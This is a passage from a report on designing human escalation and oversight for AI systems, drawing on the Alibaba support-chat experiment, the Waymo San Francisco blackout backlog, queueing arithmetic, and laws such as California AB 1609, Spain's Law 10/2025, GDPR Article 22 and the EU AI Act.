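Participants did best when they knew about the deferral but did not see the AI's prediction. They classified 61.9% of images correctly, compared with 58.4% when they received no information about the AI system. Across all conditions, knowing about the deferral raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%, while seeing the prediction lowered it from 60.2% to 57.8%. The researchers suspect that people concentrated harder once they realised an image was difficult.

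The AI system was right about only half of these images, so its predictions were poor advice. That is fairly typical of cases escalated for low confidence, but not of cases escalated by a fixed rule. If an employee reviews a $240 refund request only because it exceeds a $200 limit, the AI system may be 93% likely to be right, and hiding its answer would withhold useful information.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied clinicians who diagnosed pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) with help from an AI model. The researchers identified 28 of the model's 135 predictions on which its accuracy averaged only 10%. Its accuracy on the other 107 averaged 91%. Some clinicians used a version that could withhold the 28 bad predictions. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed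 more conditions that patients had.

One possible reason is that clinicians took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. If so, a handover note should state "the AI system could not decide" instead of leaving the field blank. The experiment also gave withholding an advantage it wouldn't have in practice, because the researchers chose which predictions to hide by checking them against the right answers. Withholding based on a real confidence score would hide some correct predictions and show some wrong ones.

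For low-confidence cases, a sensible design would show the employee the request, the evidence and the reason for the escalation, and reveal the AI system's conclusion only after the employee has recorded a decision. Neither experiment tested that sequence, and it takes longer than approving a proposal. But the employee must always see what the AI system has already told the customer, because an employee who doesn't know that it promised a refund can't explain why the shop is refusing one.

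### The Alibaba experiment

The best evidence on what happens after a handover in customer service comes from the Alibaba experiment, which randomly assigned 647 support workers to two groups. From 15 to 31 August 2024, 302 of them supervised the AI system on the chats Alibaba considered suitable for it and handled their other chats themselves. The other 345 handled every chat without the AI system. Wang and colleagues compared how each group's results had changed since the first half of the month, using 680,676 chats.

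Only 5.8% of the chats were eligible for the AI system. The results differed sharply between eligible chats and the rest:

| Effect of introducing the AI system | Eligible chats | Other chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of chat | 16.8% shorter | 1.8% shorter | 3.2% shorter |
| Customer rating (five-point scale) | Down 0.412 | Up 0.091 | No clear change |
| Customers who returned with the same problem within seven days | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

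Customers whose chats went to the AI system first were clearly less satisfied. They may also have been more likely to make contact again, but the evidence for this is less certain than the table suggests. In the main analysis, which groups results by worker and day, the rate of repeat contacts was 2.3 percentage points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. When Wang and colleagues grouped the same data by hour, the difference was 2.5 points and statistically significant.

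The improvement in other chats is more surprising, because the AI system took over so little of the work. Average ratings across all chats stayed about level only because the small gain applied to 94% of them and the large loss to 6%. If both effects stayed the same size, the average would start to fall once about 18% of chats were eligible. The real figure could well differ, since workers with more free time might improve their other chats further.

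Wang and colleagues also compared outcomes by what triggered the escalation. They paired each chat that the AI system started with a similar one that a worker in the other group handled from the beginning. The table shows the differences within these pairs. They treat the coefficients from a logarithmic model as percentages, which is nearly exact for small effects but not for large ones, so the table also gives the converted figures.

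| How the AI system's part ended | Chats | Length as reported | Length converted | Repeat contacts | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alarm | 4,879 | 19.1% longer | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Frustration alarm | 954 | 40.8% longer | 50% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.928 |
| Worker stepped in | 1,362 | 9.5% longer | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.524 |
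| No escalation | 3,874 | 64.6% shorter | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.858 |

After technical escalations, customers were about as satisfied as if a person had handled the whole chat. The chats took longer, partly because customers had first spent time with software that couldn't help.

Chats that the AI system finished alone took about half as long as the human ones, and customers were no more likely to return with the same problem, but ratings fell by almost a full point. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked how the AI system communicated, not the solutions it gave. Ratings after frustration alarms fell by 0.928, hardly more than in chats where no worker stepped in. Much of that drop may therefore have come from the AI system's part of the conversation, whatever the worker did afterwards.

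### Why frustrated customers were harder to help

Wang and colleagues propose that workers received frustrated customers too late, saw little chance of rescuing the chat and so tried less hard. They compare this to learned helplessness, the psychological theory that people stop trying after learning that their actions make no difference.

The chat records give this explanation some support. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages after a frustration alarm, compared with 10.0 after a technical alarm and 9.9 when they had stepped in themselves. A language model rated the workers' messages and classed workers as taking the initiative in 44% of chats after frustration alarms, compared with about 57% in the other two groups. They showed as much empathy after frustration alarms as in other chats, but asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions. Two research assistants checked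 a sample of the model's ratings and mostly agreed with them.

Still, a difference of one message is modest. Workers also contributed only 43% of the rounds in these chats, compared with 65% after technical alarms, but this is at least partly because they joined late. A worker who takes over after six rounds of a ten-round chat can contribute at most 40% of the rounds.

The explanation is also less certain than the overall results because the alarms did not occur at random. Workers ended up with or without the AI system by chance, so the drop of 0.412 in ratings is good evidence of its effect. But a frustration alarm fired only if the customer became frustrated. Wang and colleagues matched chats on 12 characteristics, including the type of problem, the worker's past performance, and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message. Even so, two customers can open with the same polite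 question, and one may lose patience much sooner. The matched human chats include both kinds of customer, while the chats with frustration alarms include mainly impatient ones, who might have given lower ratings to a person as well.

The comparison with workers who stepped in early has a similar problem, since they chose which chats to take over. There are also few ratings, so the true declines could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.3 points for frustration alarms (446 rated chats) and from 0.2 to 0.9 points for workers' own interventions (418 rated chats). These ranges overlap, so ratings alone don't establish that stepping in early works better. The difference in repeat contacts is clearer.

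Pay may also explain some of the results. Alibaba paid a quality bonus on chats that weren't eligible for the AI system, but apparently paid for eligible chats by volume alone. This would have given workers a financial reason to focus on the ineligible chats, where ratings rose. Pay can't explain why workers tried harder after technical alarms than after frustration alarms, because it was the same for both.

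A company could test whether earlier handovers to staff improve customer ratings by making its frustration alarm more sensitive in a random half of chats. It would have to compare all the chats in each half, not only the escalated ones, because a more sensitive alarm also escalates chats with customers who are only mildly annoyed. If ratings were higher in the half with the more sensitive alarm, the company could weigh that benefit against the extra work for its staff.

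### When escalations arrive faster than people can handle them

Earlier handovers usually mean more handovers, and someone has to be free to take them. Suppose one reviewer can handle 10 cases an hour. In the simplest model of a queue, where cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion, in hours, is

1 ÷ (cases the reviewer can handle per hour − cases that arrive per hour)

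With eight arrivals an hour, the average is 1 ÷ (10 − 8), or half an hour. With 9.5 arrivals, it is two hours, although the reviewer has only 19% more work. With 9.9, it is 10 hours. Delays grow quickly because a reviewer can't use a quiet half-hour in the morning to review cases that arrive in the afternoon. With more than 10 arrivals an hour, the queue keeps growing until arrivals slow down or someone else helps.

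This can make a threshold that looks best on paper a poor choice in practice. The shop's test on 1,000 past refunds found that a threshold of 0.90 cost least, assuming that reviewers are always right. Now suppose that the shop receives 32 refund requests an hour, has one reviewer and loses $1 in goodwill for every hour that an escalated customer waits:

| Escalate below | Escalations per hour | Average time to a decision | Cost per 1,000 refunds, ignoring delay | Cost including delay |
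|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.9 | 7 minutes | $4,740 | $4,747 |
| 0.80 | 4.5 | 11 minutes | $4,020 | $4,045 |
| 0.90 | 9.6 | 2.5 hours | $3,540 | $4,290 |
| 0.95 | 17.6 | Keeps growing | $3,840 | Keeps growing |

Once the shop counts the delay, 0.80 is cheaper than 0.90. At 0.95, the queue would grow by about 61 cases in an eight-hour day. A second reviewer sharing the queue would cut the average time at 0.90 from 2.5 hours to about eight minutes, but each reviewer would be idle about half the time unless they had other work.

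*Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) studies how to make decisions about automation and staffing together. In its model, tasks of several types arrive one after another. The company can try a chatbot on each task, which costs money and may fail. Any task the chatbot doesn't resolve joins a queue for a person, who can work on only one queue at a time. Using the chatbot more leaves less work for the person, so the company should consider automation and staffing together.

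Their rule is to use the chatbot on a task when

*r* × *p* × *Q* ≥ *V*

Here *r* is the cost of leaving a task of that type unfinished, *p* is the estimated chance that the chatbot resolves it, *Q* is the number of similar tasks already waiting for a person, and *V* sets how reluctant the company is to spend money on the chatbot. If *r* is 1 and *V* is 4, for example, a chatbot that resolves 80% of address changes starts on them once five are waiting. If it resolves only 25% of billing disputes, it starts on those once 16 are waiting. The person works on the type of task with the highest combination of cost, queue length and speed of handling.

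The company doesn't know at first how good the chatbot or the person is at each type of task, so the rule learns from results. It uses optimistic estimates so that it keeps trying options it has little data about. Montanari and colleagues prove that the extra loss per task from having to learn shrinks towards zero as the number of tasks grows. The proof assumes that people have some spare capacity when the chatbot is doing as much as it can, because no routing rule can make up for having too few staff.

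In Montanari and colleagues' simulation, the person would have about two and a half times as much work as they could handle if the chatbot were always off, but would be busy about 68% of the time if it were always on. The rule outperformed both fixed policies, which also ignored queue length when choosing the person's next task. This supports adjusting automation to the queue, but the data were artificial, and the researchers did not test the kind of confidence threshold a refund desk would use.

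The model also leaves out the main risk at a refund desk, which is that the chatbot confidently pays the wrong refund. In the model, the chatbot either resolves a task or passes it on. If the shop lowered its threshold whenever the queue was long, the chatbot would pay more wrong refunds at the busiest times. The shop could reasonably do this for $24 refunds, where a mistake costs little, while keeping its $200 limit however many customers are waiting.

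### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led to a queue of requests for human help that average figures don't predict. The power cut affected nearly a third of the city and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the traffic jams.

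Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a later filing with California's transport regulator. Some signals went dark as early as noon, and the cars coped well at first. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above the usual level. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some of them at the intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

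The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) report that a stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. The agency counted 42 reported incidents with self-driving cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, so stopping new rides did not clear the streets immediately. The agency warns that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

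People who tried to report the problem also had to wait. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of the two hours and 36 minutes of calls on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A company that expects surges in escalations therefore needs a separate channel for urgent reports.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's account fits that view. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. It kept the same rule for when cars should ask as its fleet grew, so more cars could ask at once.

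In February 2026, Waymo's *Advice, not control* reported about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This ratio can work because an answer usually takes seconds, and Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. But outsiders can't judge how much spare capacity the agents have, because all seven companies Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

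A ratio based on ordinary days also assumes that cars need help at different times, but in a power cut, hundreds of cars need the same help at once. The queue formula similarly treats each arrival as independent. A refund desk could have the same problem if a courier's tracking system failed. The AI system would suddenly have low confidence in its decisions about every missing parcel, and a team that normally handles 10 escalations an hour might receive 300.

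Waymo responded by reducing the number of questions its cars ask. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now sets off an internal alert, and staff can mark a whole area as having a blackout so that cars there ask less often. The shop could group escalations by reason and let a manager decide once for all 300 parcels: "Tell customers that tracking is down, and don't pay refunds for missing parcels until tomorrow." This is much faster than 300 separate reviews, but one wrong decision affects 300 customers. Asking fewer questions also means that people check fewer of the system's decisions. Waymo reports that its cars handled the vast majority of dark signals successfully, but it doesn't report how often an agent's answer had prevented a mistake.

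### Specialist supervisors or mixed roles

Companies also have to decide whether the people who take over cases should do only that. A specialist supervises the AI system and handles its escalations full time, while an employee in a mixed role also serves some customers from start to finish. Alibaba's workers had mixed roles, and the gains in their other chats are the main evidence for this arrangement.

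Workers with the AI system switched away from their other chats slightly less often and spent about six seconds less away from each one, compared with an average of 213 seconds. This change is small and may not fully explain the higher customer ratings. The experiment had no group of specialists, so it shows that mixed roles with the AI system improved the other chats compared with having no AI system, but not that mixed roles work better than specialist ones.

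Wang and colleagues expect specialists to notice frustration earlier and respond more willingly, which would help with the chats that went worst. They also expect specialists to lose skills and become emotionally exhausted, because they would no longer solve ordinary problems and would spend all day with customers the software had already failed to help. These predictions are plausible, but the experiment did not measure any of them. It couldn't have detected much loss of skill, since it lasted 17 days and about 94% of the chats remained ordinary human ones. Alibaba then gave the AI system to all its workers on 1 September, so a longer comparison was no longer possible.

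The concern about skills is still reasonable. An employee who has never calculated a partial refund by hand may not notice that the AI system has used the wrong discount. In a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, support staff kept much of their speed when their AI assistant went down, but they had still been answering customers themselves while using it. A specialist who steps in only after the AI system fails gets less of that practice and sees a less typical set of cases.

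Specialists may also lack situational awareness, an understanding of what is happening in a case and what is likely to happen next. Waymo sends each request to an available remote agent with the right training, who answers it and returns to a shared pool rather than watching particular cars. This uses staff time efficiently, but the agent has to understand the scene from scratch in a few seconds. An Alibaba worker could follow a chat before taking it over, but only while handling other chats.

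Mixed roles should shorten waits. Suppose the shop has two employees who can each handle 10 cases an hour, and it receives eight escalations and eight ordinary requests an hour. If one employee takes only escalations and the other only ordinary requests, both kinds of customer wait half an hour on average for a result. If both employees take whatever comes next, the average falls to about 17 minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has a queue. This assumes that both are equally good at both jobs and can start on an escalation as soon as they are free, which is harder for someone handling three other chats.

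A company can combine the two arrangements. Waymo has a general pool for routine questions and a smaller team of senior staff for collisions and contact with the police. Technical escalations went well at Alibaba under mixed roles, so the shop could let all its employees take them. It could send frustrated customers to a few experienced employees who are free to respond quickly. Those employees could spend one day a week on ordinary refunds to stay in practice and get a break from angry customers.

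Regular practice can also be part of a specialist's job. In a letter that the Office of Senator Markey published alongside Waymo's, Tesla writes that its remote staff rehearse simulated cases before they start work. Team leads then check a random sample of real requests, and anyone with a gap in their knowledge stops taking requests until they get more coaching. Tesla gives no results, so it is unclear how well this works. The shop could measure the effect by giving specialists and mixed-role employees the same 50 closed refunds every six months, without the AI system's answers, and comparing how many each group gets right.

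## What the law requires of human involvement

A law can require a company to let customers reach a person, to have a person take a real part in certain decisions, or to give people the power to supervise an AI system and stop it. Meeting one of these duties doesn't meet the others. A shop might connect a customer to an employee, but if the employee can only repeat the software's refusal, no person has taken a real part in the decision.

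### Access to a person in California

The governor of California signed AB 1609 (Chapter 733) on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, reproduces the final text. The law covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally and protects customers whose account address is in California.

During its regular customer-service hours, a covered business must offer a simple way to ask for a person on every channel where it provides service. A menu option, typed command or spoken request is enough if people commonly understand it. Checking messages for words like "agent" and "human" would probably comply, even though it would miss indirect requests such as "Is anyone actually reading this?"

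The business must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes or to offer a specific appointment within one business day. Pharmacies can instead return a phone call within one business hour. Once the customer is connected, the business must try to keep each hold under 15 minutes and the total time in holds, waits and escalation queues under an hour. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. The business can't present a chatbot as a human, and must disclose that it is a chatbot if a reasonable person would probably be misled.

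The appointment option makes the law less strict than a 15-minute limit alone would be. If one employee can handle 10 escalations an hour and eight arrive, almost half the customers will wait more than 15 minutes under the simple queue model. The business could hire another employee, or it could offer those customers a call the next morning. The text even seems to let a business offer only appointments.

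Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Only public prosecutors can sue. Summaries of the law often get these details wrong. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) gives only the $5,000 figure, while GovBuddy's summary gives only the $10,000 figure and mentions a rule-making power for the attorney general that isn't in the final text.

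The law doesn't specify whether each late connection is a separate violation. If it is, 100 of them could cost up to $995,000. But a business meets the good-faith standard if it uses commercially reasonable and practicable standards designed to achieve compliance, so one afternoon of late connections is unlikely to lead to a fine. Emergencies and computer outages are also valid excuses. It is less clear whether an outage at another company would excuse a shop, for example if a courier's tracking system fails and 300 customers ask for a person at once.

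### The dispute over the time limit

District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, sponsored the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) sets out the arguments for it. Rick Chavez Zbur, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, argued that automated systems misunderstand complex problems, repeat scripted answers and cut people off, which can have serious consequences for someone who needs housing or health care. Labour unions added that companies use chatbots to replace qualified staff. The unions have an interest in protecting those jobs, but the complaint about service may still be right.

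The committee's analysis also quotes a company's survey of 594 consumers, published in 2024. 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately, but only 16% of that group would wait 11 minutes or more. These results support a right to reach a person, but suggest that 15 minutes is longer than most people want to wait. The survey also predates today's AI models.

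The original bill, which the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) announced in January, was much stricter and would have required businesses to provide a person within five minutes. In March, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) that companies use chatbots partly because demand rises and falls, and that a five-minute rule would force them to hire more staff instead. It also pointed out that the bill didn't require companies to record response times, so the attorney general would have to prove repeated delays from customers' complaints alone.

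By mid-April, legislators had changed the limit to 15 minutes and required only a good-faith effort, according to California State Assembly's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026). This partly answered the objection about demand, but the enforcement problem got worse. The successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) show that legislators also dropped a requirement for companies to run a complaints process, and the final law still doesn't require them to log response times.

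The Reason Foundation would prefer a standard based on whether customers get their problems solved, by a person or by software. That standard would remain relevant as AI improves. But Alibaba's customers gave lower ratings to chats that the AI system finished alone, although they were no more likely to return with the same problem. Under that standard, those chats would count as successes. Whether the law should protect people from service that works but that they dislike is a political question.

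The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed the bill in a June letter, *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026). They argued that fixed time limits make employees hurry, force companies to staff for peak demand, and make it harder to prioritize fraud and safety cases. The appointment option addresses much of this concern, because a company can take a fraud report immediately and schedule a routine question for the next day.

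Legislators accepted some of the Chamber's requests, such as using the account address to establish residence and listing outages as an excuse. They did not accept its requests to let companies require customers to try the chatbot first, or to lower the first fine to $2,500 and give companies a chance to fix the problem before being fined.

The Chamber also asked whether any employee satisfies the 15-minute limit, or only one who can solve the problem. The final text leaves this open. It defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides service or support for the business, without requiring any skill or authority. A company could probably comply by quickly connecting customers to someone who can't issue refunds, as long as any further queues stay within the one-hour limit.

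### Other ways to write an access law

California already had a law for food delivery platforms that is closer to what the Chamber wanted. *AB-578 Food delivery platforms* (California Legislature, 2025) lets a platform use an automated system first, but requires it to promptly connect the customer to a person if the system can't address the concern. The law sets no limit in minutes and doesn't specify who decides that the automated system has failed. If that decision is left to a chatbot, it may wrongly classify an unsolved problem as solved.

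Spain's Law 10/2025 (BOE, 2025) is stricter than either Californian law. It covers basic services such as energy, transport and post, as well as other companies with at least 250 employees, more than €50 million in annual turnover or a balance sheet above €43 million. Banks and telecoms companies follow their own sector's rules first. *How does the Customer Services Act 10/2025 of 26 December affect insurers?* (García Caballero and Muelas García, 2026) gives 28 December 2026 as the end of the adaptation period.

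| | AB 1609 | Food delivery law | Spain's Law 10/2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the customer can get a person | On request, during service hours | When the automated system can't address the concern | On request, at any point in the conversation |
| How quickly | Good-faith effort within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | Promptly | 95% of requests in under three minutes, on average |
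| Who the person is | Anyone who provides service or support for the business | A natural person | A trained operator, with a right to ask for a supervisor |
| How authorities check | Prosecutors must show a violation | No specific method | The company must prove compliance and pay for regular audits |

The Spanish law deals with two weaknesses in AB 1609. Companies must measure their own performance and keep the records for at least five years, so an inspector doesn't have to rely on complaints. A dissatisfied customer can ask for a supervisor during the same call or chat, and if that takes more than three minutes, the company can call back the same working day. The time limit is badly worded, because "95% on average" could mean that 95% of customers must wait less than three minutes, or that the average wait among 95% of them must be below three minutes, which would allow some much longer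 waits.

None of these laws depends on how confident the AI system is, so an escalation rule based only on a confidence threshold would break all three, however well the company had calculated the threshold. None of them stops the employee from using AI, though, so a clerk could answer the customer with AI advice or approve AI-written replies.

### When a decision needs a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Cancelling a contract has a legal effect, and the regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant one.

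Many $240 refunds probably don't reach that level, although a lawyer could argue that refusing money owed under a contract has a legal effect. The shop has a weaker case if its software closes a customer's account for suspected fraud or refuses to let someone pay in instalments.

European data protection authorities read Article 22 as a ban with exceptions. A company can make such a decision automatically only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health information. The customer who returned a coat late because she was in hospital has given the shop health information, so the shop has good reason to keep messages like hers out of any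 significant automated decision.

A company can't avoid these rules by adding a person who approves everything. The authorities' 2017 guidelines require more than "a token review", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the EU extended Article 22 in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA calculated their score. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The judges were concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would escape Article 22, and the lender might be unable to explain a score it hadn't calculated.

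Suppose the shop buys fraud scores from another company, and a clerk closes every account that scores above 80. The clerk clicks the button, but the score determines the outcome, so the company that sells the scores may be making automated decisions under Article 22. The SCHUFA case involved two organisations, so it doesn't directly settle what happens when the clerk follows the shop's own AI system. In that situation, the main issue is whether the clerk's review is real, and the EDPS doubts that a review is real when the reviewer relies heavily on the software.

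### The UK's test

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone.

The larger change is that UK companies can generally make significant decisions automatically if they tell people about the decisions, let them respond, offer human intervention and let them contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the reform as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards (Inside Privacy, 2026). A company using the same refund software in Dublin and London might therefore need to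 meet one of the three exceptions in Dublin but only provide the safeguards in London.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Involvement happens while the company is making the decision, and determines whether the decision is solely automated. Intervention is a review after the decision, at the affected person's request, by someone who could change the result. If the software closes an account on Monday and an employee reopens it on Wednesday after a complaint, the company has provided intervention, but Monday's decision was still solely automated.

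The ICO lets organisations choose between these routes. On recruitment, it writes that employers can either involve people meaningfully and consistently or automate the decision and apply the safeguards. This seems more honest than an approval step that nobody takes seriously, but it means that UK law often doesn't guarantee a person's judgment before a decision takes effect.

The details could still change because ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is draft guidance from 31 March. The regulator plans to use it for a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. In May, a draft ICO impact assessment (2026) cited evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026), the regulator then asked for evidence on AI agents by 20 November, including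 their security, their logs and which organisation is legally responsible for the data. On 13 November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

### Which cases have had a person's real involvement

The EU and UK tests apply to each decision, so a company can't apply them to a workflow as a whole. The table below is an interpretation of the tests, since neither law uses these names for the modes.

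| Mode | Decisions with real involvement | Decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Human-augmented | Those where the employee weighs the facts | Those where the employee just follows a score |
| Human-in-command | Proposals the employee examines and could change | Proposals the employee approves unread |
| Human-in-the-process | The decision reserved for the person | Other decisions in the same case |
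| Human-in-the-loop | Escalated cases that an employee decides before the result takes effect | Every case the AI system completes alone |
| Human-on-the-loop | Cases the supervisor takes over or properly reviews in time | All the others |

A log full of approvals is weak evidence of real involvement, even though approval looks safest because every case has an employee's name on it. A clerk who approves 400 proposals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and may miss as much as the coding testers did. The shop would have stronger evidence if it could show how often clerks change proposals, how many planted errors they catch and what information they see.

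With a fixed step, what the person decides matters. Suppose a warehouse employee records that a pair of shoes is "worn", and the software then refuses the refund and closes the customer's account for abuse. The employee judged the shoes, but nobody considered whether to close the account. A service manager who can refuse a $50,000 repair has clearly taken part in that decision. If the manager doesn't answer and the software goes ahead after two hours, no person has taken part, so the log needs separate entries for "approved" and "timed out" for legal reasons too.

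Escalation most sharply divides cases into those with human involvement and those without. In the shop's invented test of 1,000 refunds, a threshold of 0.90 sent 300 to an employee. The other 700 had no human involvement, however much attention employees gave to the 300. A manager chose the threshold, but that doesn't count as involvement in the 700 cases, because the manager was setting a policy and never looked at them.

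Even escalating a case to a person may not meet the legal requirement for human involvement. For example, an AI agent might ask an employee only which of two orders a customer means, then decide by itself to refuse a refund. The employee answered a factual question but didn't consider the refusal.

A confidence threshold also selects cases for human review by the wrong legal criterion, because the law applies to decisions that seriously affect people, however confident the software is. If the software calculates a 99% probability that a customer is committing fraud, it closes the account without human review. A shop that wants a person involved in such decisions needs a fixed rule in addition to its threshold, such as "An employee must decide every account closure".

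### The power to supervise and stop

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with the design of high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. A refund chatbot usually isn't high-risk, but software that decides whether customers can pay in instalments could be if it assesses their creditworthiness.

Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and organisations that use them must assign the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples on the right are invented:

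| What the overseer must be able to do | Example for credit-scoring software |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Know that it performs poorly for people with short credit histories |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Assess some applications before seeing the score |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether 0.8 is a probability of repayment or only a ranking |
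| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Accept an applicant whom the software would refuse |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | Halt all refusals while engineers look for a fault |

Article 14 mostly requires that people have these powers, not that they use them in every case. A human-on-the-loop design, in which one person supervises many decisions, could therefore comply if that person can actually follow what is happening. The Act is stricter about software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

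The duty on automation bias is probably the hardest to check. A company can keep certificates showing that it trained its staff about the problem, but these don't show that the staff catch more errors.

A stop button is easier to test, but the system also has to end up in a safe state. Suspending Waymo's service during the San Francisco power cut, for example, did not clear the streets immediately. Credit software is easier to halt, but someone still has to deal with the waiting applicants.

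The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 14 is therefore not yet binding on these systems. But Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so a company that uses credit software already has to consider what part a person plays in its decisions.

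In November 2026, UK prime minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Such an agreement would be human-in-command in the policy sense and wouldn't by itself require anyone to approve an AI's work.

### Who is responsible when the person gets it wrong

Adding a person to a workflow can also change who is blamed. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* compares arrangements by treating the software as a theoretical computer that can question a person. In the simplest arrangement, the software does the whole job and the person only monitors it. In another, the person takes a single action at the end, like a clerk pressing an approval button. In the most involved, the software and the person interact repeatedly, and each answer can affect what the software does next.

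The paper argues that there is an unavoidable trade-off between assigning legal responsibility and explaining technically how the system reached its result. On a refund desk, a single approval is easy to explain because the log shows one proposal and one answer, but the clerk may have had little influence on the proposal. If the clerk and the software exchange 10 messages about a case, the clerk has much more influence on the result, but it is harder to work out which message led to a mistake.

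*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* also points out that these arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and warns against making that person a scapegoat. It criticises UK and EU law for focusing on certain arrangements that may not achieve what lawmakers want.

Suppose a clerk approves a $240 refund that the shop already paid last week. The log will show the clerk's name, whoever is responsible. If the screen showed the earlier payment and the clerk had time to read it, the clerk is at least partly responsible. If the screen left it out, the clerk had no reasonable way to catch the mistake, but the screen's designers did. If a manager set a target of 400 approvals a day, the manager shares the responsibility.

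The same difficulty arises with the Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin. The remote agent gave the wrong answer, but the company decided what to ask, what the agent could see and what the car would do after a "No". An investigation that looks only at the agent's answer could miss a problem with those choices that would mislead the next agent too.

AB 1609 avoids part of this problem by making the business, not the employee who answers late, liable for penalties. The GDPR's duties also fall mainly on organisations. But neither stops a company from disciplining a clerk for an error that its own workflow made likely. A fair internal rule would hold reviewers responsible only for errors they had the information, time and authority to prevent. To apply it, the company would have to record what was on the screen, how long the reviewer had and which answers the software allowed, as well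 as the reviewer's name.
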